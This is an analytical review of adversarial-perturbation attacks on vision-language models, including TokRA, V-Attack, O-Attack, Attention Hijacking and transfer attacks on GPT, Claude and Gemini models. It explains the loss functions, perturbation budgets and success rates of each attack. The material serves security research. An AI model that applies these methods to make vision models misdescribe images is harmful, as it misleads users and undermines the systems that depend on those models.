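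Longer tokens also have more influence on the average. Qi and colleagues found that the lengths of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens range from about 10 to about 1,000. If five of the 576 tokens had a length of 1,000 and the rest had a length of 10, those five would contribute almost as much total length as the other 571 combined. According to *V-Attack* (2025), the unusually long tokens tend to carry information about the whole scene. The attack may therefore match the average mostly by changing a few tokens that summarise the scene. That would help explain why it changes even general descriptions, but Qi and colleagues measured token lengths in LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder differs from the one in Janus.

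Experiments that remove tokens suggest instead that much of the information about an object is in the tokens at its position. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) replaced those tokens with an average token, which significantly impaired the model's ability to identify the object. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found, in three VLMs, that removing the object's tokens did far more damage than removing an equal number at random. The models still classified the object correctly in 20–30% of cases, which suggests that some of the information, or at least a good clue from the context, is elsewhere in the image.

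Even if object information sits mainly in a few tokens, an attack that adjusts the average can still change it, because the equal shift affects the object's own tokens along with all the others. Localisation is still a reason to expect incomplete replacement, since the source object's tokens start with the strongest evidence for it and a uniform shift may not erase that evidence.

### A tank described as an ambulance

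Zini, Addad and Kapusta (August 2026) later applied a similar attack to four other VLMs and used a stricter judge, in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. They altered a photograph of a military tank so that Granite-Vision-3.2-2B described an ambulance. They too attacked only the vision encoder, reducing the mean squared error between the altered image's embedding and the target's. They define the embedding as the encoder's output and do not say whether they average it over patches, so the study cannot show whether averaging helps or hurts the attack.

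The main experiment used 1,000 source images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each paired with a random target image. The attack ran for 50 steps. Each VLM then described the altered image in one sentence, and a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged whether that sentence had the same main idea as the description of the target. A passing mention of one object from the target would not normally count as a match. The table gives the average success rates over four runs.

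| Budget, as a share of the pixel range | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | FastVLM-7B | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (about 13/255) | 9.2% | 41.2% | 26.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 (about 26/255) | 20.9% | 47.1% | 27.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.20 (51/255) | 25.0% | 45.9% | 29.5% | 1.6% |

Zini and colleagues describe the alterations as imperceptible. This is plausible for the smallest budget, which they used for the tank and which is within the usual range, but doubtful for the largest, which lets a pixel's value change by up to a fifth of the full scale.

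The attack may not have worked on Phi-3.5-Vision at all. About 12% of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, so both photographs would show a dog in about 1.4% of random pairs. In those pairs, a correct description of the source could pass as a description of the target. The measured success rates are only slightly higher than 1.4%.

Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, but their untargeted attack, which only pushes the image's embedding away from its starting point, changed the model's description in at least 93% of cases. This attack was about as effective on every other model. The encoder in Phi-3.5-Vision is therefore easy to disturb, but the targeted attack failed to steer its embeddings toward the target.

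Part of that failure may be due to the optimisation. Quadrupling the budget hardly helped on three of the four models, which suggests that the budget was not the main obstacle. The attack also ran for only fifty steps, while Salman and colleagues sometimes needed thousands. It needs a different implementation for each model, because the models expose their internal vectors in different ways. The differences between columns could therefore reflect how well each implementation worked as well as how robust each model is.

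Attacking only the encoder takes less computation than attacking the whole model. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in these four models. On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. Zini and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could prepare an image on an open model and use it against any system with the same encoder. They leave transfer between different VLMs to future work, and the failure to transfer between the two sizes of Janus is a reason for caution.

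### When the encoder's answer does not reach the text

An attack can disturb an encoder without controlling the answer, which also depends on what the language model does with the shifted representation. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested one target, "A coconut.", on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 200 COCO photographs. They first altered each image against the encoder alone, with a budget of 16/255, and then refined it against the whole model. The word "coconut" appeared in the model's free description of only 38 images.

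To see where the attack failed, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the internal vectors at each layer into a ranking of all 152,064 vocabulary entries. At the language model's input, the alteration had raised "coconut" by an average of 5,724 places for the 38 susceptible images and 3,619 for a sample of 50 resistant ones. By the last layer, the word was still 3,754 places above its rank on the unaltered photographs for the susceptible images, but 1,580 places below it for the resistant ones. The reversal happened at around layers 15 to 18 of 28.

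Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the language model determines the outcome by amplifying the altered signal in some images and suppressing it in others. The reversal is evidence for suppression, although it is a correlation from one model and one target word. Another of their measurements is harder to trust, because the rank of "coconut" after the word "A" was 3,488 for all 200 photographs, altered or not. They treat this as a fixed property of the model, but it could equally mean that the pictures had no influence on the measurement.

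Their grouping of the images also suggests that the encoder matters more than they say. They classed 153 images as resistant because the encoder-stage loss stayed above a threshold, which means the first part of the attack had not fully worked on them. It did work on the other 47, and the model named a coconut in 38 of those.

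## Matching every visual token: the attack on Qwen3-VL

TokRA (token-level representation alignment) pushes each visual token of the source image towards its counterpart in the target image. An attack that matches only the average of the tokens can leave much of the source image intact in the individual tokens. Zhang and colleagues published TokRA in September 2026 and tested it mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. With a budget of 4/255, the attack made the model name the target, confirm that it was present and deny that the source was present for 38.2% of image pairs. It did almost as well on video with a budget of only 1/255.

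### Comparing tokens position by position

TokRA depends on the fixed position of the tokens in Qwen3-VL, each of which covers one block of 32 by 32 pixels. Zhang and colleagues resize the target image to the source's dimensions so that every token has a counterpart. If the source shows a dog and the target a cat, token 40 then comes from the same block of both pictures.

The language model receives four streams of these tokens. The main stream comes from the last of the encoder's 27 layers, and the three extra DeepStack streams come from layers 8, 16 and 24. TokRA computes the cosine similarity between each token and its counterpart, averages it over all positions and streams, and reverses the sign:

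L(x) = −(1/4) Σ_s (1/N) Σ_i cos(f_s,i(x), f_s,i(x_target))

Here f_s,i(x) is token i of stream s for the altered image x, and N is the number of tokens per stream. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when every token points in the same direction as its counterpart.

This loss removes the source as it adds the target. Suppose (4, 0) stands for a dog and (0, 4) for a cat. If a token moves from (4, 0) to (1, 3), its similarity to the cat rises from 0 to 0.95 and its similarity to the dog falls from 1 to 0.32.

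A perfect match is generally out of reach, because each block contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, while its tokens in the four streams contain 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers. TokRA enforces the budget by writing each pixel's change as

δ = ε · tanh(δ_raw)

and optimizing δ_raw, which can take any value. The tanh function squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, so the change never exceeds ε. With a budget of 4/255, a raw value of 0.5 changes the pixel by about 1.8 intensity steps, and a raw value of 3 changes it by just under 4. After 500 rounds of optimization, the researchers round the image to whole intensity steps. At 1/255, each value can therefore only fall by one step, stay the same or rise by one step.

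The attack is white-box, meaning it needs the weights of the vision encoder and of the small networks that produce the four streams. Zhang and colleagues tested the altered images only on the model for which they had computed them, and they didn't test compression or rescaling. Their budgets therefore measure how much they had to change an image to replace one object with another under ideal conditions. An attack on a real system would probably need a larger budget.

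### A stricter test of success

The test images were 469 pairs of COCO photographs, some with closely related subjects and some with unrelated ones. Qwen3-VL labeled the main subject of each photograph with one word. The researchers then asked four questions about each altered image, each in a separate conversation: what the main object was, how to describe the image in one sentence, whether the target was in the image, and whether the source was in the image.

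An attack meets the strict criterion only if the model names the target, answers "Yes" about the target and answers "No" about the source. All four answers must also be intelligible. The content of the one-sentence description doesn't count, because the model is free to choose which object to put at its centre. Zhang and colleagues sort every attempt into one of four states:

| Outcome state | Condition |
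|---|---|
| Degeneration | At least one answer is not valid language |
| Source retention | All answers are valid, but the model does not confirm the target |
| Partial replacement | The model confirms the target, but fails to name it or to deny the source |
| Complete replacement | The model names the target, confirms it and denies the source |

The name "source retention" is a little misleading, because it also includes images for which the model denies both objects. "Complete replacement" refers only to the main subject, so the rest of the scene may still come from the source.

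One AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged all the answers, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones. This matters more for naming the main object than for the yes-or-no questions, which left little to judge. For the object's name, the judge had to accept synonyms but reject broader terms, such as "animal" for a dog, and narrower ones.

### Results on photographs

The table gives the share of image pairs with complete replacement and the share in which the model at least confirmed the target.

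| Budget | Qwen3-VL, complete | Qwen3-VL, target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL, complete | Qwen2.5-VL, target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

At 16/255, complete replacement on Qwen3-VL reached 72%. As the perturbation grows, the target appears in the answers well before the source disappears. At 4/255, 42.4% of the pairs were partial replacements, slightly more than the complete ones. The model named the target as the main object in 54.2% of pairs, so at least 16% met this requirement for complete replacement but failed another, most likely because the model also confirmed the source.

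The attack did not cause all of the confirmations. In the same study, a different attack at 1/255 had almost no effect on the answers, but Qwen3-VL still confirmed the target in 8.1% of pairs, presumably because some source photographs also contain the target or something similar. This 8.1% is a reasonable baseline for the 35.0% at 2/255. The strict criterion avoids this problem because an unaltered photograph would almost never meet it.

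The results on Qwen2.5-VL make it unlikely that TokRA exploits a quirk of one encoder. Qwen2.5-VL has no DeepStack streams, and its encoder uses attention within local windows, as *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes. Its tokens still correspond by position, because the model merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one token (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). With 469 pairs, each success rate has a margin of error of up to about four and a half percentage points, so these figures don't establish a difference between the two models. Both models come from the same company, however, and may share other features that affect the attack.

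### Aligning fewer streams works better

TokRA aligns all four streams to change everything the language model receives about the image. Zhang and colleagues also tried other combinations on Qwen3-VL at 4/255, and two of them beat the full method.

| Tokens aligned | Complete replacement | Target named | Target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main stream only | 12.6% | 22.2% | 45.6% |
| DeepStack streams only | 50.1% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
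| All four streams (TokRA) | 38.2% | 54.2% | 80.6% |
| All four streams, before the merging network | 47.1% | 62.5% | 89.6% |

The strong result for the DeepStack streams is surprising because *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* found no such effect when it recoloured an object in those streams and asked the model for its colour. In Qwen3-VL-8B, recolouring the object in the DeepStack streams changed none of the answers, while recolouring it in the main stream changed about 65%.

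The findings are compatible because the choice of streams in TokRA affects only what the attack optimizes, and all four streams still come from the same altered pixels. Only three encoder layers separate layer 24 from the main stream, so an image that matches the target at layer 24 probably matches it fairly well in the main stream too. An attack optimized only at layer 27 can leave the earlier layers close to the source, much as the first layers of ViT-B barely changed in Islam and colleagues' experiment. The DeepStack streams would then carry source features to the language model.

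Those features could matter even though they had no effect on colour answers. The DeepStack study also found that the later streams gain influence when the main stream is degraded. In Qwen3-VL-32B, conflicting DeepStack features changed 20% of answers about stripe direction when the main stream was clean, and 81% when it came from a mildly blurred image. An adversarial alteration may weaken the main stream similarly. Qwen2.5-VL fits this explanation. It has no extra streams through which the source could leak, and aligning its single stream gave 33.0% rather than 12.6%.

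### Why video takes a smaller budget

Qwen3-VL processes video in pairs of sampled frames, and TokRA optimizes each pair separately. The researchers tested it on 128 pairs of five-second clips. At a budget of 1/255, replacement was complete in 35.9% of clip pairs, and the model confirmed the target in 70.3%. At 2/255, these figures rose to 63.3% and 90.6%. On photographs, a budget of 1/255 produced almost no complete replacements.

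Because the sample is small, the 35.9% has a margin of error of about eight points, which is far too little to close the gap with photographs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference may arise because the clips and photographs come from different datasets. The frame pairs may also help the attacker, though no experiment has tested this. A still image fills both frames of its pair, so the attacker has only one picture to alter. In a video, the attacker can alter the two frames independently, which doubles the number of adjustable pixel values behind each token from 3,072 to 6,144.

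The video attack is also more fragile than its small perturbation budget suggests. It alters only the frames the model will sample, so a system with a different sampling rate would process frames the attacker never altered. The researchers also stored their altered frames losslessly, whereas ordinary video compression can change pixel values by more than one step.

### Forcing an answer instead of changing the picture

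For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran an output-space attack on the same images. It adjusts the pixels until Qwen3-VL answers the question "What is the main object in this image?" with the target's label. Complete replacement levelled off at about 24% from 4/255 onwards. At 4/255, this attack did better than TokRA at making the model name the target, which is what it was optimized to do. It did much worse when the question changed, because the model often described something else as the main object or still confirmed the source.

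How a language model chooses words helps to explain this. When it names the main object, "cat" and "dog" are alternatives for the same place in the answer, so raising the probability of "cat" lowers that of "dog". When the question is whether there is a dog, the alternatives are "Yes" and "No". The attack's loss does not reward a "No", and the evidence for a dog may still be in the visual tokens.

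The levelling-off itself is weaker evidence, because the attack stops as soon as the label is the model's top choice. Each step changes a pixel value by at most 0.5/255, so an attack that reaches its goal within eight steps never uses more than 4/255 and gains nothing from a larger budget. Zhang and colleagues stop early because further optimization damages the model's language, but because of this rule, the 24% is not a ceiling for output-space attacks in general.

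Such attacks can still work when the question changes if the attacker prepares for it. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) optimized an image against many instructions. At 4/255, the image made LLaVA produce one exact sentence in reply to 94% of new instructions. They also tried to make the model answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, and tested it with 20 questions whose answers depended on the tower's location. This worked for none of the questions at 4/255 and for 10% at 16/255. Unlike the fixed sentence, the false fact required a different answer to suit each question.

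Later attacks gave finer control over the text. *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VMA, which raises the probability of every token in a chosen sequence. It uses a smoother optimization method than the standard attack, which had failed to produce exact sentences on LLaVA. VMA made four VLMs produce the chosen text in about 90% of 500 combinations of image, prompt and target sentence.

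VMA also scored between 99% and 100% on hallucination at 4/255, but this test was much easier than replacement. The researchers asked about an object that was in the photograph and counted a denial as a hallucination. The attack only had to turn a "yes" into a "no", without making the model report something that wasn't there.

*Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a forced answer often disappears when the user asks something else. A language model's attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next word. The researchers found that when the forced answer survived a new question, the answer's words still drew mainly on the image tokens. When it failed, the question's tokens had regained their influence.

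Their attack therefore adds a second term to the loss. In a random 40% of the attention heads (the units that compute these weights), this term penalizes the image whenever image tokens get less than 1.5 times as much attention, on average, as text tokens. The table shows how often InternVL-2.5, another open VLM, gave the exact target response at 16/255.

| Question asked | Standard output-space attack | Attention Hijacking |
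|---|---|---|
| The one used in the attack | 92.8% | 97.8% |
| A rephrasing of it | 34.1% | 97.1% |
| An unrelated question | 3.5% | 95.7% |

The attention term matters most for unrelated questions. In a separate test with one target response, removing it lowered the success rate from 99.6% to 14.0% on unrelated questions, but only from 99.6% to 90.7% on rephrasings. The attack also optimizes each image against several wordings of the question and reduces its step size over time, and these two measures seem to be enough for most rephrasings.

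For hallucination, Wang and colleagues used the fixed response "No, there is nothing in the image". At 16/255, an AI judge marked 95.6% of the answers to new questions as wrong, compared with 22% for unaltered photographs. The altered image again produces a denial, not an invented object. A fixed-response attack could not meet the strict criterion even with perfect control, because that criterion requires three different answers from the same image (the target's name, "Yes" and "No"). A representation attack can meet it because the model still answers the question it receives, but from altered evidence.

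### Erasing the source without adding a target

Other attacks have the opposite weakness. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, aims only to disrupt a model's answers. It uses 20 prototypes, each an average of the features of similar COCO images. For each new image, the attack pushes the tokens away from their original values and towards the least similar prototype, concentrating on the patches that receive the most attention.

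At 2/255, this reduced LLaVA-1.5's score for agreement with human captions from 115.5 to 6.1, and its F1 on POPE from 84.5 to 29.6. With an F1 that low, the model must have missed most of the objects that were present. If its answers had not depended on the picture at all, an F1 of 29.6 would mean it said "yes" to only about a fifth of the questions.

Zhang and colleagues turned PA-Attack into a targeted attack by replacing the prototype with the features of a target image. The modified attack never achieved complete replacement on a photograph. Qwen3-VL denied the source for 7.5% of photographs at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 30.9% at 16/255, but it named the target for fewer than 1%. On video at 16/255, it denied the source in 74.2% of cases and named the target in 3.9%.

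It is less clear why the modified attack failed. The main text of the study attributes the failure to a global objective that ignores position, but the appendix gives a loss that matches tokens position by position, just as TokRA does. The attack also differs from TokRA in aligning only one layer of the encoder and in moving pixels in steps of 4/255, which is very coarse when the whole budget is 4/255 or less. Coarse steps can't be the full explanation, since the attack also failed at 16/255. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that position matching makes TokRA work.

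It is much better evidence that suppressing one object and injecting another are separate tasks. The encoder attacks by Zini and colleagues show the same imbalance. They nearly always disturbed the description but produced the target's description far less often. An attacker can erase an object by pushing the tokens in almost any direction away from it, but to add one, the attacker has to reach the particular region that the language model associates with the target. An output-space attack can get a target word into the answer without disturbing the rest of the visual evidence, so it tends to add an object without erasing another.

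TokRA did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within 500 steps, so Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for that model. LLaVA-1.5 is still vulnerable to other attacks, since the untargeted PA-Attack severely degrades its captions at half of TokRA's usual budget. But position-by-position replacement has been shown only on two Qwen models.

### When both images end up in one description

In one example, the source photograph shows a dog on sunlit stone steps and the target shows a tabby cat. After the source was altered within a limit of 4/255, Qwen3-VL named a cat, confirmed that a cat was present and denied that a dog was, so the attempt counted as a complete replacement. When asked for a detailed description, the model described the tabby cat on the stone steps from the source photograph. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic fusion, where one coherent description combines content from the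 source and the target.

A video example at 1/255 went further, with a film scene as the source and a video of someone peeling a potato as the target. The model described a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but it placed the action outdoors and included the woman and the "SHALIMAR" watermark from the film. When asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which was in neither video. That answer alone made the attempt fail the strict criterion, although the description would have misled anyone who relied on it.

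Fusion resembles ordinary scene-based guessing, such as reporting a microwave in a kitchen that has none, because both produce a plausible scene that doesn't exist. The image may contain no trace of the guessed microwave, but the cat and the steps both come from actual photographs, and the steps are correctly reported from the source. The altered tokens probably contain evidence of both.

Zhang and colleagues interpret fusion as the language model rationalizing contradictory visual signals. The cat on the steps may have a simpler explanation, since cats can lie on stone steps and the model may just be describing the mixture it received. The banana looks more like a guess. Something long that a person peels is often a banana, so the model may have filled in the missing identity from its expectations, much as it would on an unaltered picture. If so, one altered video produced both kinds of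 error, because the attack made the model report peeling and the model then guessed the fruit as it ordinarily would.

The study presents these cases as illustrations and does not count how often fusion occurs. The 42.4% partial replacement rate at 4/255 doesn't measure this either, because it is based on separate short answers, while fusion occurs within a single description. Fusion also occurs when replacement is complete, as with the cat on the steps.

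## Changing one object, and reaching models whose weights are hidden

TokRA needs the weights of the model it attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models' weights private, so attackers have to develop an attack on a surrogate model and transfer it. Early attempts mostly failed, but by autumn 2026 the best published attacks made leading models describe something close to the target image in about 67% to 77% of attempts, at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

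Nearly all of these attacks replace the whole scene. V-Attack is designed to turn one object into another, such as a dog into a cat, without changing the lawn and fence behind it.

### From one surrogate to several

AttackVLM (Zhao et al., 2023) uses CLIP or a similar open encoder as its surrogate. It alters the source image until the vector for the whole image matches the target's. The target can be an image or a sentence, because CLIP places images and text in the same space.

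AttackVLM transfers poorly to recent commercial models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy re-tested it on 100 image pairs in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026). Each model described both the altered image and the target, and an AI judge scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. With a success threshold of 0.3, the attack succeeded in 0% to 4% of attempts on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On five open models, it succeeded in 5% to 48% of attempts, depending on the model and the surrogate.

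*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines why such attacks fail. The unsuccessful perturbations resembled uniform noise and had no clear semantic detail, so commercial models ignored or misread them. The paper's attack, M-Attack, takes a random crop of the altered image at each step and matches it to the target image or to a crop of the target. Because the crop's position and scale change between steps, the optimization favors patterns that resemble the target's content wherever the crop falls.

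M-Attack also uses three CLIP encoders instead of one. Each divides images into patches of a different size, and Li and colleagues argue that the different sizes capture complementary information, from whole objects to fine details. The paper's title reports a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, which were among OpenAI's strongest models when the paper appeared in March 2025.

FOA-Attack (2025) keeps the whole-image match and adds a local one. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and extends it. The attack groups the patch vectors of each image into clusters, then pairs the clusters of the two images by optimal transport, which finds the assignment with the smallest total mismatch.

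Suppose the source has one cluster for a dog and one for a lawn, while the target has one for a cat and one for a sofa. The distance between two clusters is 1 minus their cosine similarity. If the distance is 0.3 between dog and cat and 0.7 between lawn and sofa, that matching has a total distance of 1.0. If it is 0.8 between dog and sofa and 0.9 between lawn and cat, the alternative has a total of 1.7. The attack favours the smaller total, so it moves the dog patches mainly towards the cat and the lawn patches mainly towards the sofa, wherever they are in the picture. TokRA can require fixed positions because its attacker knows the victim's patch grid, but an attacker without that knowledge has less reason to require them.

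Strict pairing forces every cluster to move towards one in the target, even a cluster with no counterpart there, such as a patch of sky when the target has none. Such a match may reflect a coincidence in one surrogate. The 2026 version, IAU-FOA, relaxes the pairing requirement when a match is weak. It also varies the brightness and colour balance of the altered image during optimization, so that the pattern doesn't depend on one exact rendering.

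Jia and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested the results on six commercial models with 100 image pairs. The full attack succeeded in 85.5% of attempts. Without local matching the rate fell to 69.2%, and without the brightness and colour variations it fell to 67.5%. Going back to strict pairing lowered the full attack's rate by only about four points, a small difference for a test of this size.

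### Why an alteration carries over to other models

The usual explanation is that different encoders rely on similar features. Many learn from large collections of captioned photographs from the web, and features that help match a cat with the word "cat" in one collection will help in another. An image that contains faint versions of these shared features can therefore mislead more than one encoder.

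A simple calculation shows why several surrogates help. Suppose the pixel changes that move an encoder's output towards "cat" have a part shared by all encoders and a part specific to each. Let the shared part have length 1 and each specific part length 3, all at right angles to one another. The best direction for one surrogate then has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the best direction for the victim. Averaging the directions of three surrogates shrinks the specific parts relative to the shared part, which raises the similarity to 0.16. As the number of surrogates grows, the similarity approaches 0.32.

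These numbers look small, but random noise on a 224 by 224 colour image would typically have a similarity of only about 0.003.

*V-Attack* reports results that fit this account. An alteration computed on LLaVA-1.5's own CLIP encoder scored 0.554 out of 1 on LLaVA's captions, but 0.445 on GPT-4o, 0.283 on InternVL and 0.210 on DeepSeek-VL. Computing the alteration on three other CLIP encoders instead lowered the LLaVA score slightly, to 0.504, but raised the other scores to 0.668, 0.536 and 0.560, respectively.

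This also helps explain why the attack failed to transfer between the two sizes of Janus. It used one encoder and no random crops, so nothing discouraged patterns specific to the 7B model.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of V-Attack's researchers, directly measured how similar encoders are. It used centred kernel alignment, which passes the same images through two encoders and compares how each encoder arranges them relative to one another. A high value means that images with similar vectors in one encoder tend to have similar vectors in the other. The paper compared two CLIP encoders with those of LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5 on 1,000 captioned COCO photographs. The late layers resembled each other, but the closest match was not always between the final layers, which most earlier attacks rely on.

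O-Attack therefore matches the target in several late layers at once. It also uses captions of both images and randomly switches off parts of the surrogate models during optimization. Adding the late visual layers to an otherwise identical version raised average success on six models from 60.7% to 71.2%. This is reasonable evidence that similar geometry helps alterations transfer, but the experiment didn't vary the training data, so it doesn't establish that similar data produced the geometry.

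Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared the attention maps of ten encoders on the same image and found that the maps concentrated on different regions. Their attack, VISTA, covers parts of the source image, records how a VLM's description changes, and concentrates the alteration on the parts that change the description most when covered. This VLM can be the model under attack or an open model.

This step seems to matter much more for some victim models than for others. Without it, success fell from 70% to 19% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5. IAU-FOA used no such guidance and still succeeded in 74.4% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 under a stricter criterion, so the step isn't essential even for Claude.

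### Success rates on commercial models

All these studies use similarity scores from an AI judge, but their thresholds differ. Jia and colleagues and Nie and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, which should mean that the two descriptions share a main subject. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy set it at 0.3. They also compared the judge with people on 300 samples and found 93.7% agreement.

The bigger problem, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that similarity scores don't measure whether a description still mentions the source, so descriptions that mix source and target can pass, as they could in the Janus study. The success rates below are therefore more comparable to TokRA's rate for confirming the target than to its rate for complete replacement.

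Two of the studies, both from October 2026, tested the same attacks on the same two commercial models with a budget of 16/255.

| Model | Study | Threshold | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | The study's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Jia and colleagues | 0.5 | 30.9% | 34.0% | 77.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 0.3 | 81% | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Jia and colleagues | 0.5 | 42.5% | 47.4% | 74.4% |
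| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 0.3 | 9% | 20% | 64% |

(VISTA's figures are for the version guided by an open model.)

The lower threshold could explain the difference on Gemini, because it counts more attempts as successes, but not the difference on Claude, where the study with the lower threshold reported far lower rates. Sampling error is also too small to explain the Claude difference, even with only 100 pairs. The two studies used different sets of surrogates and slightly different prompts, and one or both may greatly affect the results on Claude. Until someone resolves the conflict, a success rate for M-Attack or FOA-Attack on any one commercial model deserves little trust.

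For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether newer models resist better. M-Attack's rate on OpenAI's models was over 90% in early 2025. Jia and colleagues measured 28.5% on GPT-5.5, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 96% on GPT-5.

The newer attacks give somewhat more consistent results. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on five recent commercial models with 1,000 image pairs each. It succeeded in 55.7% to 61.4% of attempts on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaging 66.7%. On six slightly older models, the average was 75.0%. These figures are more reliable than the 85.5% from the test of the attack's parts. The 100 pairs in that test were evidently easy, since two rival attacks also did about ten percentage points better on them than on the full 1,000.

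In September 2026, Nie and colleagues reported that O-Attack averaged 77.1% on ten leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. M-Attack averaged 36.2% and FOA-Attack 44.0% with the same three CLIP surrogates. Four of the ten models have public weights, but the attack did not use them.

An attacker without access to a model's weights must alter the image more visibly to succeed as often as one with access. On six of these models, O-Attack's average success rate fell from 81.4% at a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. M-Attack reached only 12.2% at 8/255. With access to the weights, TokRA made Qwen3-VL confirm the target in 98.3% of pairs at that budget. The criteria and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

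More reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model. O-Attack succeeded in 64% of attempts on GPT-5.5 without reasoning and in 70% at high reasoning effort. VISTA's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 64% without extended thinking and 60% with it. Differences this small may be due to chance. Longer reasoning still starts from the same altered visual tokens, so it may only elaborate on the mistake.

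### Why patch features mix in the rest of the scene

An attacker who wants to change only the dog in an image needs features that represent the dog and little else. An encoder's final patch features are a poor choice because they contain information from the whole image.

The mixing happens in the encoder's attention steps. At each one, the encoder computes a value vector v_j for every patch j, using only the vector that has arrived for that patch. It also computes weights a_ij, which add up to 1 for each patch i and determine how much patch i takes from every other patch. Patch i then receives the sum

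o_i = a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + … + a_in v_n

Let (4, 0) stand for dog content and (0, 4) for grass. If a patch on the dog gives 30% of its attention weight to itself and 70% to a patch of grass, it receives 0.3 × (4, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 4) = (1.2, 2.8), which is mostly grass. The encoder adds this to the patch's existing vector and processes the result further. An attack that pushes the patch's final feature towards "cat" therefore alters a mixture of dog and grass content.

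*V-Attack* targets the value vectors in the last attention step, before the encoder adds them together. This avoids the last round of mixing, but the vectors entering that step have already been mixed in all the previous ones. So the value vectors' position can't fully explain why they are more local.

In the patch features of CLIP-L/14, a few entries are much larger than the others. The same entries stand out in the vector for the whole image and are largest in the unusually long tokens that summarise the scene. They are far less prominent in the value vectors, so the calculation that produces those vectors seems to suppress scene-wide information and keep more of what is specific to the patch.

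To check this, the researchers compared both kinds of vector with words. For "dog", the closest value vector had a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the text, against 0.22 for the closest patch feature. For "horse", the figures were 0.33 and 0.25. These peaks come from individual examples, and a higher peak alone wouldn't prove that a vector is more local. The similarity maps are more convincing, because the high scores form a clear region over the animal with value vectors but are scattered across the image with patch features.

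The best evidence comes from a version of V-Attack that targets patch features but is otherwise identical. It did worse than the original on every model tested, in both captioning and question answering.

### Finding the dog and turning it into a cat

V-Attack needs no target image. The attacker supplies two pieces of text, one for the source object and one for its replacement.

Before comparing anything with text, the attack mixes the value vectors with one another, weighted by how similar they are. Patches of the dog are then mixed mainly with other patches of the dog. On DeepSeek-VL, this step raised the score on questions from 0.521 to 0.636 but barely changed the score on captions.

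The attack then locates the source object. For each patch i, it computes the cosine similarity s_i between the value vector and the text "dog", and it keeps the patches whose similarity exceeds

τ = (max s_i + min s_i) / 2

If the highest similarity in the image is 0.28 and the lowest is 0.04, the threshold is 0.16. A patch with a similarity of 0.21 counts as part of the dog, and one with 0.10 doesn't. Because the threshold depends on the image, the rule selects some patches even in a picture with no dog.

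The objective, which the attack maximizes, applies only to the selected patches:

L = Σ_k Σ_i [s_i(cat) − s_i(dog)]

Here k runs over the surrogate encoders and i over the patches selected in each one. Suppose a patch starts with a similarity of 0.28 to "dog" (the source) and 0.20 to "cat" (the target), so it contributes −0.08. If the alteration changes these to 0.15 and 0.27, it contributes 0.12. Unlike an attack that only rewards similarity to the target, this objective also penalizes any remaining similarity to the source.

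Location matters more than the exchange between value vectors. Without location, the score on DeepSeek-VL's questions fell from 0.636 to 0.463. The objective doesn't protect the rest of the scene, because it ignores the other patches, and a change to the dog's pixels can still affect them through the encoder's attention. In examples from GPT-4o, however, the model still described the surroundings correctly. In one, it described an apple next to a black office telephone on a desk, and only the apple was false.

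### Results by model and task

The main test used 300 COCO photographs at a budget of 16/255. GPT-4o picked the most prominent object in each photograph and chose a replacement from the same broad category, such as a raccoon for a bulldog or a pizza for a chocolate cake. The test therefore doesn't cover substitutions across broad categories, such as a bus for a dog.

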